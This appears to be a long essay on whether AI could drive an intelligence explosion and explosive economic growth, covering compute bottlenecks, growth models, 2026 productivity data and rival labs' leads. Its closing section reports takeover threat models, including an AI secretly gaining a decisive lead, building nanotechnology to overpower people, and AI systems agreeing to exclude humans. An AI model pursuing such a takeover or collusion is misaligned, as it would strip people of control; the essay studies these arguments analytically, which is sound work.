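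That calculation assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher the more easily researchers can replace compute with better planning.

| Value of σ | What extra researchers achieve with fixed compute | What a software explosion requires |
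|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | They make up for scarce compute | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | They partly make up for it | r above 3, if compute is two thirds of research input |
| Below 1 | They help only up to a limit | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

The last requirement is implausible. If ideas got easier to find in this way, a fixed human workforce could cause an explosion without AI.

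Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, these data give σ = 2.58, meaning that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

They then counted experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs, instead of raw compute. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This measure gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

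The data can't settle which measure is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, but the second estimate depends on how that number changed, so Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

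The dispute is about whether small experiments reveal what will work at full scale. Researchers already use them to predict how larger models will perform. But some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, matter mainly at large scales. If researchers could rely on experiments a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. AI that was better at designing and interpreting small experiments could therefore ease the compute limit without new chips.

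A value of σ below 1 could still allow a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) uses a formula with σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight in that formula, the limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 32 at σ = 0.83, but only 4 at 0.67 and 2 at 0.5. With a 30-fold speed-up, more than two years of progress would take a month, though progress couldn't keep accelerating.

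Real companies also keep buying chips. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The added compute helps sustain progress, but if the largest training runs grow as fast as total compute, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run stays the same.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. Training AI on problems with checkable answers can make up for some of the missing text. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI system can change some code and measure whether training gets faster. Biology is harder, because many answers require slow, expensive experiments.

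A shortage of data might therefore limit what the loop produces more than the loop itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. In its model, progress in the narrow abilities can accelerate without progress in the broad ones accelerating too.

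### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does nine tenths of research tasks instantly and people still have to do the rest. If every task is indispensable, research becomes at most ten times as fast, even after all human researchers move to the remaining tenth. The limit is higher if extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), research capacity could rise a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, and about 370-fold at the paper's preferred value of 0.61.

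Tadepalli's main complaint about earlier models is that they treat better AI as simply more AI. Under the usual equation, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Efficiency includes doing the tasks better.

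More efficient AI isn't enough, because the tasks that only people can do still limit progress. More capable AI isn't enough either. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. Even if AI learns to do every remaining task, the company has at most 10,000 researchers' worth of labour until AI becomes more efficient.

An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate, 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon from the AI evaluator METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

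If longer tasks are harder to automate, and task lengths in AI research follow the same pattern as in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the part due to growing compute, Tadepalli puts the returns for capability at 3.45. That is well above 1, but the assumption that longer tasks are harder to automate is doubtful. Deciding which surprising result to trust might take an expert five minutes and still be harder to automate than a day of programming.

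Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. This isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how far published estimates differ. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Four estimates of its growth rate ranged from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and taken alone they would put the returns between 0.1 and 1.4. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop first.

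Uneven automation could also make progress speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software while another barely changes. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes. If AI cuts the first process's compute use to a tenth, the total falls to 55 units, but cutting it to zero would save only another five. Progress would then stall unless AI also learned to improve the second process.

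### Steps that take a fixed time

A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow the loop of AI improving AI.

In their calculation, software quality doubles about every two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast. If all improvement had to wait for three-month training runs, each run would need to deliver roughly a hundredfold gain to keep up that pace. Otherwise, the runs would have to get shorter, or most of the improvement would have to come from changes that don't require a new run, such as further training of an existing model or faster code for running it.

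More efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, as Forethought argues, but companies have often used efficiency gains to train larger models instead. Competition could lead companies to shorten runs so they can release models sooner, or to lengthen them because longer training may produce better models.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt runaway self-improvement. Most of the measurements above are newer than the paper, and they support some of its premises better than others.

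The first premise is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Thorstad disputes the claim that general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. No evidence so far comes close to establishing that. But Chan and colleagues make a more modest claim, which needs much less evidence. Their tenfold speed-up arrives after software has become about 370 times as efficient, which would take a little over three years at today's pace.

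Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. To keep Moore's law going, companies had to increase their research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking. That is right, but in the research equation each discovery also enlarges the research workforce. The estimates of r suggest that the workforce might grow fast enough to compensate, though they are too uncertain to show that it would.

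The third premise, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, has held up best. Compute for large experiments could be such a bottleneck. Thorstad illustrates the premise with the nine-tenths example, but its tenfold limit is as large as the speed-up that worries Chan and colleagues. A bottleneck can therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow a few years of very fast progress.

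Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits, such as the heat chips produce and the size of atoms. These limits are more relevant to where a software-driven explosion would end than to whether it could start.

The last premise is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, where exponential growth in compute brought roughly linear gains, and challenges believers to find a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published a year later, is such a measure. But the shape of the curve depends heavily on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times better odds against the same opponent, and linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. For self-improvement, the useful measure is how much each gain in ability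 adds to research, which doesn't depend on the units used to measure ability.

Thorstad also criticises two philosophers who defend the singularity. Nick Bostrom assumed that computers had improved steadily with constant effort, although the effort had grown enormously. David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would build proportionally more intelligent systems, citing the difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that one moment in history is little evidence of whether rapid growth can last. The same objection applies to r, which researchers have estimated from a short period in which people did nearly all of the work. An explosion would need r to stay above 1 long after that period.

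### What companies could measure

Measuring how well small experiments predict full-scale results would be most useful, because it could show whether a software explosion is possible even with unlimited AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each team improves the software. Testing those improvements at full scale would cost as much as a leading training run, so very few organisations could do it. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

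After that, companies could report how quickly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Tadepalli finds that, in the model, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Companies already have much of the information needed to calculate the rate.

To judge how close the loop is to sustaining itself, outsiders also need to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on AI labour, so they could make only a rough estimate. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, takes about 15% more research effort. Progress would therefore accelerate by itself only if each point made research at least 15% more productive.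 They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and rising.

At 9%, a one-point gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6 points, then one of about 0.35, and the effect dies away. But the 9% comes from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. The 15% would be higher if research effort has recently grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. That is likely, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

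Some of the missing evidence exists but isn't public. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

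## Would faster AI progress make the whole economy take off?

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) uses the history of computing to argue that enormous progress in one technology can have a modest effect on the economy. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, both before and after computers arrived.

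Runaway progress in AI research could also have only a modest effect on the economy. Better AI would first have to produce better technology in other fields, and then companies would have to build and sell it. An AI system might design a hundred promising drugs in a day, but doctors would still need years of trials to learn which ones worked.

### When machines can replace workers

Economists who study this question usually call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. At 30%, the economy would grow almost 14-fold in a decade.

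In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth by restoring the feedback that ended when richer people stopped having more children. If AI could replace workers, a growing economy could pay for more labour as well as more machines and research, so it could accumulate everything it needs to grow. Davidson found that, under this assumption, a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth, including some designed to explain the past century's steady growth.

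Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show how little this argument requires. They start with a simple equation:

Y = AK^α

Here Y is output, A is technology, and K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers. The exponent α measures how much output rises when the economy adds machines. Returns to research fall steeply, so doubling research spending eventually raises A by only about 25%, which corresponds to an r of 0.32 in the terms used for AI research.

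Suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research. With a fixed human workforce, α is about 0.3 and output rises about 1.5-fold. That isn't enough to pay for another doubling of both at the same pace, so growth slows. If AI workers replace people, α could be 1, because twice as many machines and AI workers could do twice as much. Output then rises 2.5-fold, the next doubling is easier to afford, and growth accelerates. This happens whenever α + r exceeds 1, so with r at 0.32, α only has to exceed 0.68. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips needs r above 1, but growth in the whole economy can accelerate with a lower r because the economy can also build more machines.

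Their second argument doesn't depend on better technology. They estimate that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested 20% of its output could add AI workers quickly enough to grow by 30% a year. The result is sensitive to that price. At $50,000 per AI worker, the same growth would require investing about 46% of output. They also argue that very rapid automation could produce a temporary surge in output, even if growth later slowed.

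After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Economists have generally expected much slower growth. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey had no question about explosive growth and no reference to AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

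### Feedback between sectors

Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy that reached a singularity within six years. Because real economies won't automate everything at once, they model a network of sectors that affect one another. Better AI helps engineers design better chips, for example, and those chips run more AI. Besides this technological feedback loop, there is an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

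Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that for growth to become explosive, a dollar spent on running AI must eventually bring in more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labour's current share of income, how quickly research returns diminish in each technology sector, and what share of tasks AI performs in each sector.

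If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, explosive growth would require automating only 13% of them. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward that threshold as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to research have diminished more slowly in chips than in other fields.

The effects start small and compound. AI would have to perform 8% of tasks to double long-run growth, but only 13% to make growth explosive. To see why, suppose each extra 1% of output leads to improvements that add another 0.5%, which then add 0.25%, and so on. The total gain is 2%. If each round adds 0.8 times as much as the one before, the total is 5%. At 0.9 times the total is 10%, and at 1 it has no limit.

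The 13% figure has two large qualifications. An economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach extreme growth. The calculation also assumes that doing much more of one task can make up for doing too little of another, so the tasks only people can do never hold everything else back.

### Hammond's objections

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that these models assume their conclusion. In the simplest version, growth continues forever if α is exactly 1, eventually stops if α is slightly lower, and takes output to infinity if α is slightly higher. Hammond thinks nobody should base a forecast on such a "knife edge".

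This is a fair criticism of the simplest model, but Erdil and Besiroglu's version works with any α above 0.68. Hammond replies that this threshold depends on r staying at 0.32, and he expects r to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. Research productivity in the United States has been halving every 13 years, but the estimate of 0.32 already includes that decline, so returns would have to worsen faster than they have so far. They might, because nobody has observed a research workforce growing nearly as fast as it does in these models.

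Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one business lead to increasing returns across the whole economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to make pizza ever more efficiently, but customers eventually get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and a better pizza oven doesn't help much with those. This argument is less convincing for AI than for ovens, because the same chips and software can work for both a pizzeria and a hamburger restaurant.

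Hammond's last objection is that people have only 24 hours a day to consume things. If the owners of AI spent all their income on building more machines, he expects production would outrun demand and end in waste, like China's empty cities. But governments and companies could still want far more medical research or military equipment, which take up little of people's time. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long.

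### What happens if half the tasks become free?

In a hypothetical repair business with 100 workers, 50 find faults and 50 fix them, and together they repair 100 machines a day. Then a free AI system starts finding every fault instantly. If nobody changes jobs, the business still repairs 100 machines a day. If the 50 fault-finders learn to fix machines, it can repair 200. After that, even a much better AI system for finding faults would not increase the number of repairs.

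Fixing is what economists call a weak link. How much a weak link limits output depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This formula, from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), holds when σ is below 1. It assumes the freed workers stay idle. The last column in the table shows what would happen if they all moved to the remaining tasks, in a simple economy where workers are the only input and half of the tasks become free.

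| σ | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | No change | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The 13% threshold belongs in the bottom row because it assumes that σ is 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, making software free would raise output by less than 1%, since software is only about 2% of the American economy. If AI did all cognitive work for free, output would rise by just under a fifth. The second estimate assumes that no office worker finds another job. If all office workers could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, the gain would be close to 50%, even without new machines.

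Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation could speed up over time, as new ideas lead to better machines, which help produce more ideas. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

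Even a few such tasks would greatly limit growth. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, making the other 95% free would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slower scenario, though, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not some tasks always need people, so we couldn't tell from growth figures which future was coming until very late.

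The simulation relies on some doubtful numbers. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had already taken over, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

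The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, although people can find new ways to do each one. In practice, a cheap technology often makes a task unnecessary. Online banking removed many of the reasons for visiting a branch without making clerks any faster at counting cash. If AI lets companies redesign work around the weak links, past estimates of σ may be too low.

The two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes if the last weak links disappear. The camps disagree mainly about how long that takes. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they expect automation to happen sooner.

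### Electric motors and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing a capable AI model is only the first step. Developers then have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last step to take decades, as it did for earlier general-purpose technologies, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

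Their main historical case is electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories took about 40 years to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a central shaft, which meant new buildings and new ways of organising workers.

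Economists disagree about whether even electricity made growth faster. Jones sees no lasting change in America's 2% growth rate (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Hammond cites earlier work on additive growth by Thomas Philippon, which found only one break in American growth in 130 years, around 1930. If Philippon is right, electricity did make growth faster, but about half a century after Edison's power station opened.

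AI may spread faster than electric motors did because its software runs on computers that people already have, while factory owners had to wait for old buildings to wear out. A sufficiently capable AI worker could also read a company's files, learn its procedures and help reorganise it, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. Slow companies would have to compete with new ones that had relied on AI from the start, though hospitals and government offices would face less of this pressure.

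Delays also don't necessarily limit growth. When Erdil and Besiroglu added investment delays of a few years to their model, growth was only slightly slower. They think regulation could hold growth down for longer, but only if most of the world kept similar rules, because any country that relaxed them would gain an advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits AI that people use as a tool better than AI that can do whole jobs, because employers already know how to take on a new worker. Their best answer is that reliability is hard to establish without years of real-world experience, and that companies won't hand over important work until they have that experience.

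### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed checking the economy for early signs of a takeoff. He reasoned that if information can easily replace labour and materials, cheaper computing should make growth soar. Productivity and wages should then rise faster and faster, and owners of machines should receive a growing share of income. If information can't easily replace other inputs, progress in computing eventually stops mattering for growth.

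American data failed five of Nordhaus's seven tests. The two it passed were a rising capital share of income and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. By extending those two trends in a straight line, he estimated that growth of 20% a year was at least about a century away.

Linear extrapolation is a poor way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate. In one of Nordhaus's own simulations, machines improve by 10% a year and replace labour fairly easily, yet growth takes about 70 years to rise sharply. An economist who ran the tests early in that simulation would have found little evidence of the coming acceleration.

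Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps a revised version of the tests up to date. On 1 July 2026, it found strong evidence of a transformation in two of its 12 indicators and mild evidence in four. The other six were neutral, including growth in output and productivity, and the researchers saw no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have been rising for a long time, and the method compares them with their 2010 levels, so an old trend can be rated "strong" without speeding up.

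Capital's share may not be a reliable signal anyway. In Jones and Tonetti's central scenario, automation speeds up growth while capital's and labour's shares hardly change. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by contrast, calls a fall in labour's share, and so a rise in capital's, the "surefire marker" that companies are adopting AI agents.

### Productivity and adoption in 2026

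The most encouraging figure for people who expect a take-off is the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate, reported by Fortune (2026), that American output per hour rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average for the past decade. Brynjolfsson pointed out that the economy grew at a healthy pace that year while adding only 181,000 jobs, a number officials had revised down from 584,000. The revision explains little of the productivity increase, because the 403,000 jobs it removed are only about a quarter of a percent of the workforce.

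CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains the rise in output per worker without any new technology. Companies had kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the surplus go. CSIS finds that this explanation fits the pattern across industries better than an AI boom does.

Quarterly productivity figures vary too much to answer this question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, but the rate had fallen to 0.3% by the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

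Many people have adopted AI, but they use it for only a small share of their work. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites one estimate that usage rose from roughly 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later, and another that about 13% of working-age adults use AI every day. By mid-2025, people used it in 5.7% of working hours, mostly for help with particular tasks.

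The time saved is smaller still, at about 2.1% of all working time by the second quarter of 2026, up from about 1.4%, according to Zacks' *Fresh Insight from FRED Generative "AI" Data*. Even if workers turned all of this 0.7-point increase into output within a single year, it would explain only about half of the gap between 2025's productivity growth and the earlier average. These figures probably exclude some of the work AI agents do without a worker present.

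Investment has grown much faster. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that the five largest data centre operators spent roughly $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and that economists expect $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. The spending shows that these companies expect large returns, but investors in new technologies have been wrong before.

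The forecasts imply different things for 2026, but most of them are compatible with ordinary growth so far.

| Forecast | Growth in 2026 | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | About 2% | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | About 5% | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ordinary | Gradual gains over decades |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | Ordinary until AI can replace most workers | Possibly above 30% this century |
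| Bayesian Investor | No specific forecast | At least 30% by 2040 |

Only the second row conflicts with the data, because American growth has been far below 5%. People who expect explosive growth can point out that AI doesn't yet replace most workers, so their condition hasn't been met. That defence will weaken if AI becomes able to do most jobs cheaply and growth stays near 2% for years afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look doubtful sooner, if output per hour began rising by 5% or 10% a year across many industries while most organisations were still working out how to use AI.

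## Would one system pull away, or would competition continue?

Growth figures combine everyone's output, so they can't show whether one company or country is pulling away from the others. This matters because the continuity model relies on selection, which requires competitors. If one AI system, or whoever controlled it, became powerful enough to decide which other systems could exist, competition would no longer determine what spreads. Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level a singleton. That decision-maker could be a superintelligent machine or an elected world government with its own army.

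Variants might still compete inside a singleton, but only as far as it allowed, so evolution there would be more like dog breeding than natural selection.

### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on their shared blog about whether one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and some later exchanges. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected it to have enormous effects. But they disagreed about how likely a single AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

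Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never became extraordinarily productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

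Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools left his team's brains as they were. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would get better at finding the next improvement each time. His best argument was that the first AI to improve itself rapidly would keep nearly all the benefit, because AI programs in 2008 couldn't exchange what they had learned. If two AIs of different designs looked at the same apple, each would store its knowledge in a form the other couldn't read, so both would find it easier to learn about apples for themselves. Improvements to an AI's own code would be even harder to pass on.

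Hanson argued from history that chimpanzees gained nothing from the rise of humans because they couldn't copy humans, while latecomers to farming and industry made large gains because information leaked more easily. He also distinguished an AI's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the knowledge it has accumulated). If AI improved mainly by accumulating content, and developers shared common standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead.

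The weak point in Yudkowsky's case was the supply of insights. Hanson calculated that twenty of them, each making an AI twice as effective, would multiply its power about a million times. He considered this far too little for a machine that started weaker than one person and had to overpower billions. He also saw no sign that so many powerful insights were left to find. Yudkowsky thought that after some years of slower progress, an AI would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to develop nanotechnology. That would turn its lead in thinking into physical power. Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for this. So they disagreed about how large a lead a takeover requires, as well as how quickly an AI could gain one.

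Yudkowsky added that his argument would still hold if the process took two years. Hanson replied that if others noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for that long.

### How the arguments have aged

Hanson expected the first machines with human abilities to be copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain copying, which makes Hanson's position look less relevant. Yudkowsky was right that an AI that could do one demanding human job could probably learn many others. Today's leading models write code, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

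But Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how easily AI systems could share what they learn. Rival models use similar designs, learn from much the same text, and can exchange knowledge in ordinary language. A company can also train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, a method called distillation. Much of what one system learns can therefore reach others within months, as Hanson expected.

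This sharing depends on the leader releasing something. Farmers couldn't hide their fields, and factory owners had to sell their goods. But an AI company could keep its best model on its own computers and use it only for research, so rivals would have no answers to copy. Staff might still leave and take ideas with them, but we can learn little from the history of farming and industry about how fast such a secret would spread.

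Continued competition among AI systems might not protect people either. Yudkowsky pointed out that even if no AI pulled far ahead of the others, they could all pull far ahead of humans and then agree to exclude humans. Hanson answered that AI systems would need property rights to keep peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. That gives AI systems a reason to keep some rules, but human societies have often protected their own members' property while taking land from outsiders.

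### What "slow" take-off means

Paul Christiano later became the best-known defender of gradual change. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he defined a slow take-off as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, even an abrupt jump in growth would qualify.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times as fast as today's. A "slow" take-off would therefore be a faster boom than the world has ever had, and a one-year doubling might follow soon after. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "smooth" would be a better word, since such a take-off could reach superintelligence sooner than a sudden one. One reason is that useful early systems would speed up work on their successors.

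Christiano argues that a worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and almost as useful. Before an AI can do all of a scientist's work, for example, another should be able to do most of it, with more mistakes. Companies would already be using that weaker AI, and it would be improving itself, only more slowly. The first very powerful system would then enter a world full of systems nearly as good, rather than one that resembled 2018.

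Nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to gradual progress that Christiano found. With too little uranium, a chain reaction dies out, so a bomb with half the uranium it needs doesn't produce half the explosion. He looked for a similar reason to expect a jump in AI and found none that convinced him, though according to Astral Codex Ten he still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance.

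A steady improvement in reliability might make a nearly useless AI valuable quite suddenly. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task without error about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. But a rival improving along the same path would reach the same reliability soon afterwards.

World output is also an awkward measure of who holds power. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that an AI system might gain decisive control before it had much effect on economic output, so smooth growth wouldn't rule that out.

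### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months behind. If the leader's capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/d)

The table compares this with the lead over a rival that is only one month behind.

| Time for capability to double | Lead over a rival six months behind | Lead over a rival one month behind |
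|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.12 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.26 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 1.41 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

If a rival stays six months behind the leader, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64 when progress speeds up from one doubling every six months to one a month. This happens even if the rival makes no mistakes and improves just as quickly as the leader did six months earlier. A smooth take-off can therefore still produce a dominant leader.

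Suppose capability is the amount of research an AI does per chip, the leader owns a tenth of the world's AI chips, and everyone else is six months behind. If six months makes the leader's AI twice as capable as the others, the leader does 18% of all AI research. If it makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable, the leader does 88%, or about seven times as much as everyone else combined.

The lead stops growing once the doubling time stops shrinking. If progress then reaches a ceiling, the rival gets there six months after the leader and the lead disappears, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. The delay can also change. Rivals with better AI might learn to copy the leader in one month instead of six, which would bring the factor back down to 2. If the leader stopped releasing its models, copying could take longer.

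### How close are the rivals in 2026?

The leading companies' released models were nearly level in May 2026. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's best model a score of 159 on its capabilities index, against 157 for Google, 156 for Anthropic and 155 for Meta. The margins of error are wider than those differences, so the scores don't establish a clear order. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points since January, or about four months of progress.

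How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared each major open model since 2024 with the first closed model to reach the same score. Most were two to six months behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists larger gaps of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, so those scores may make open models look closer than they are.

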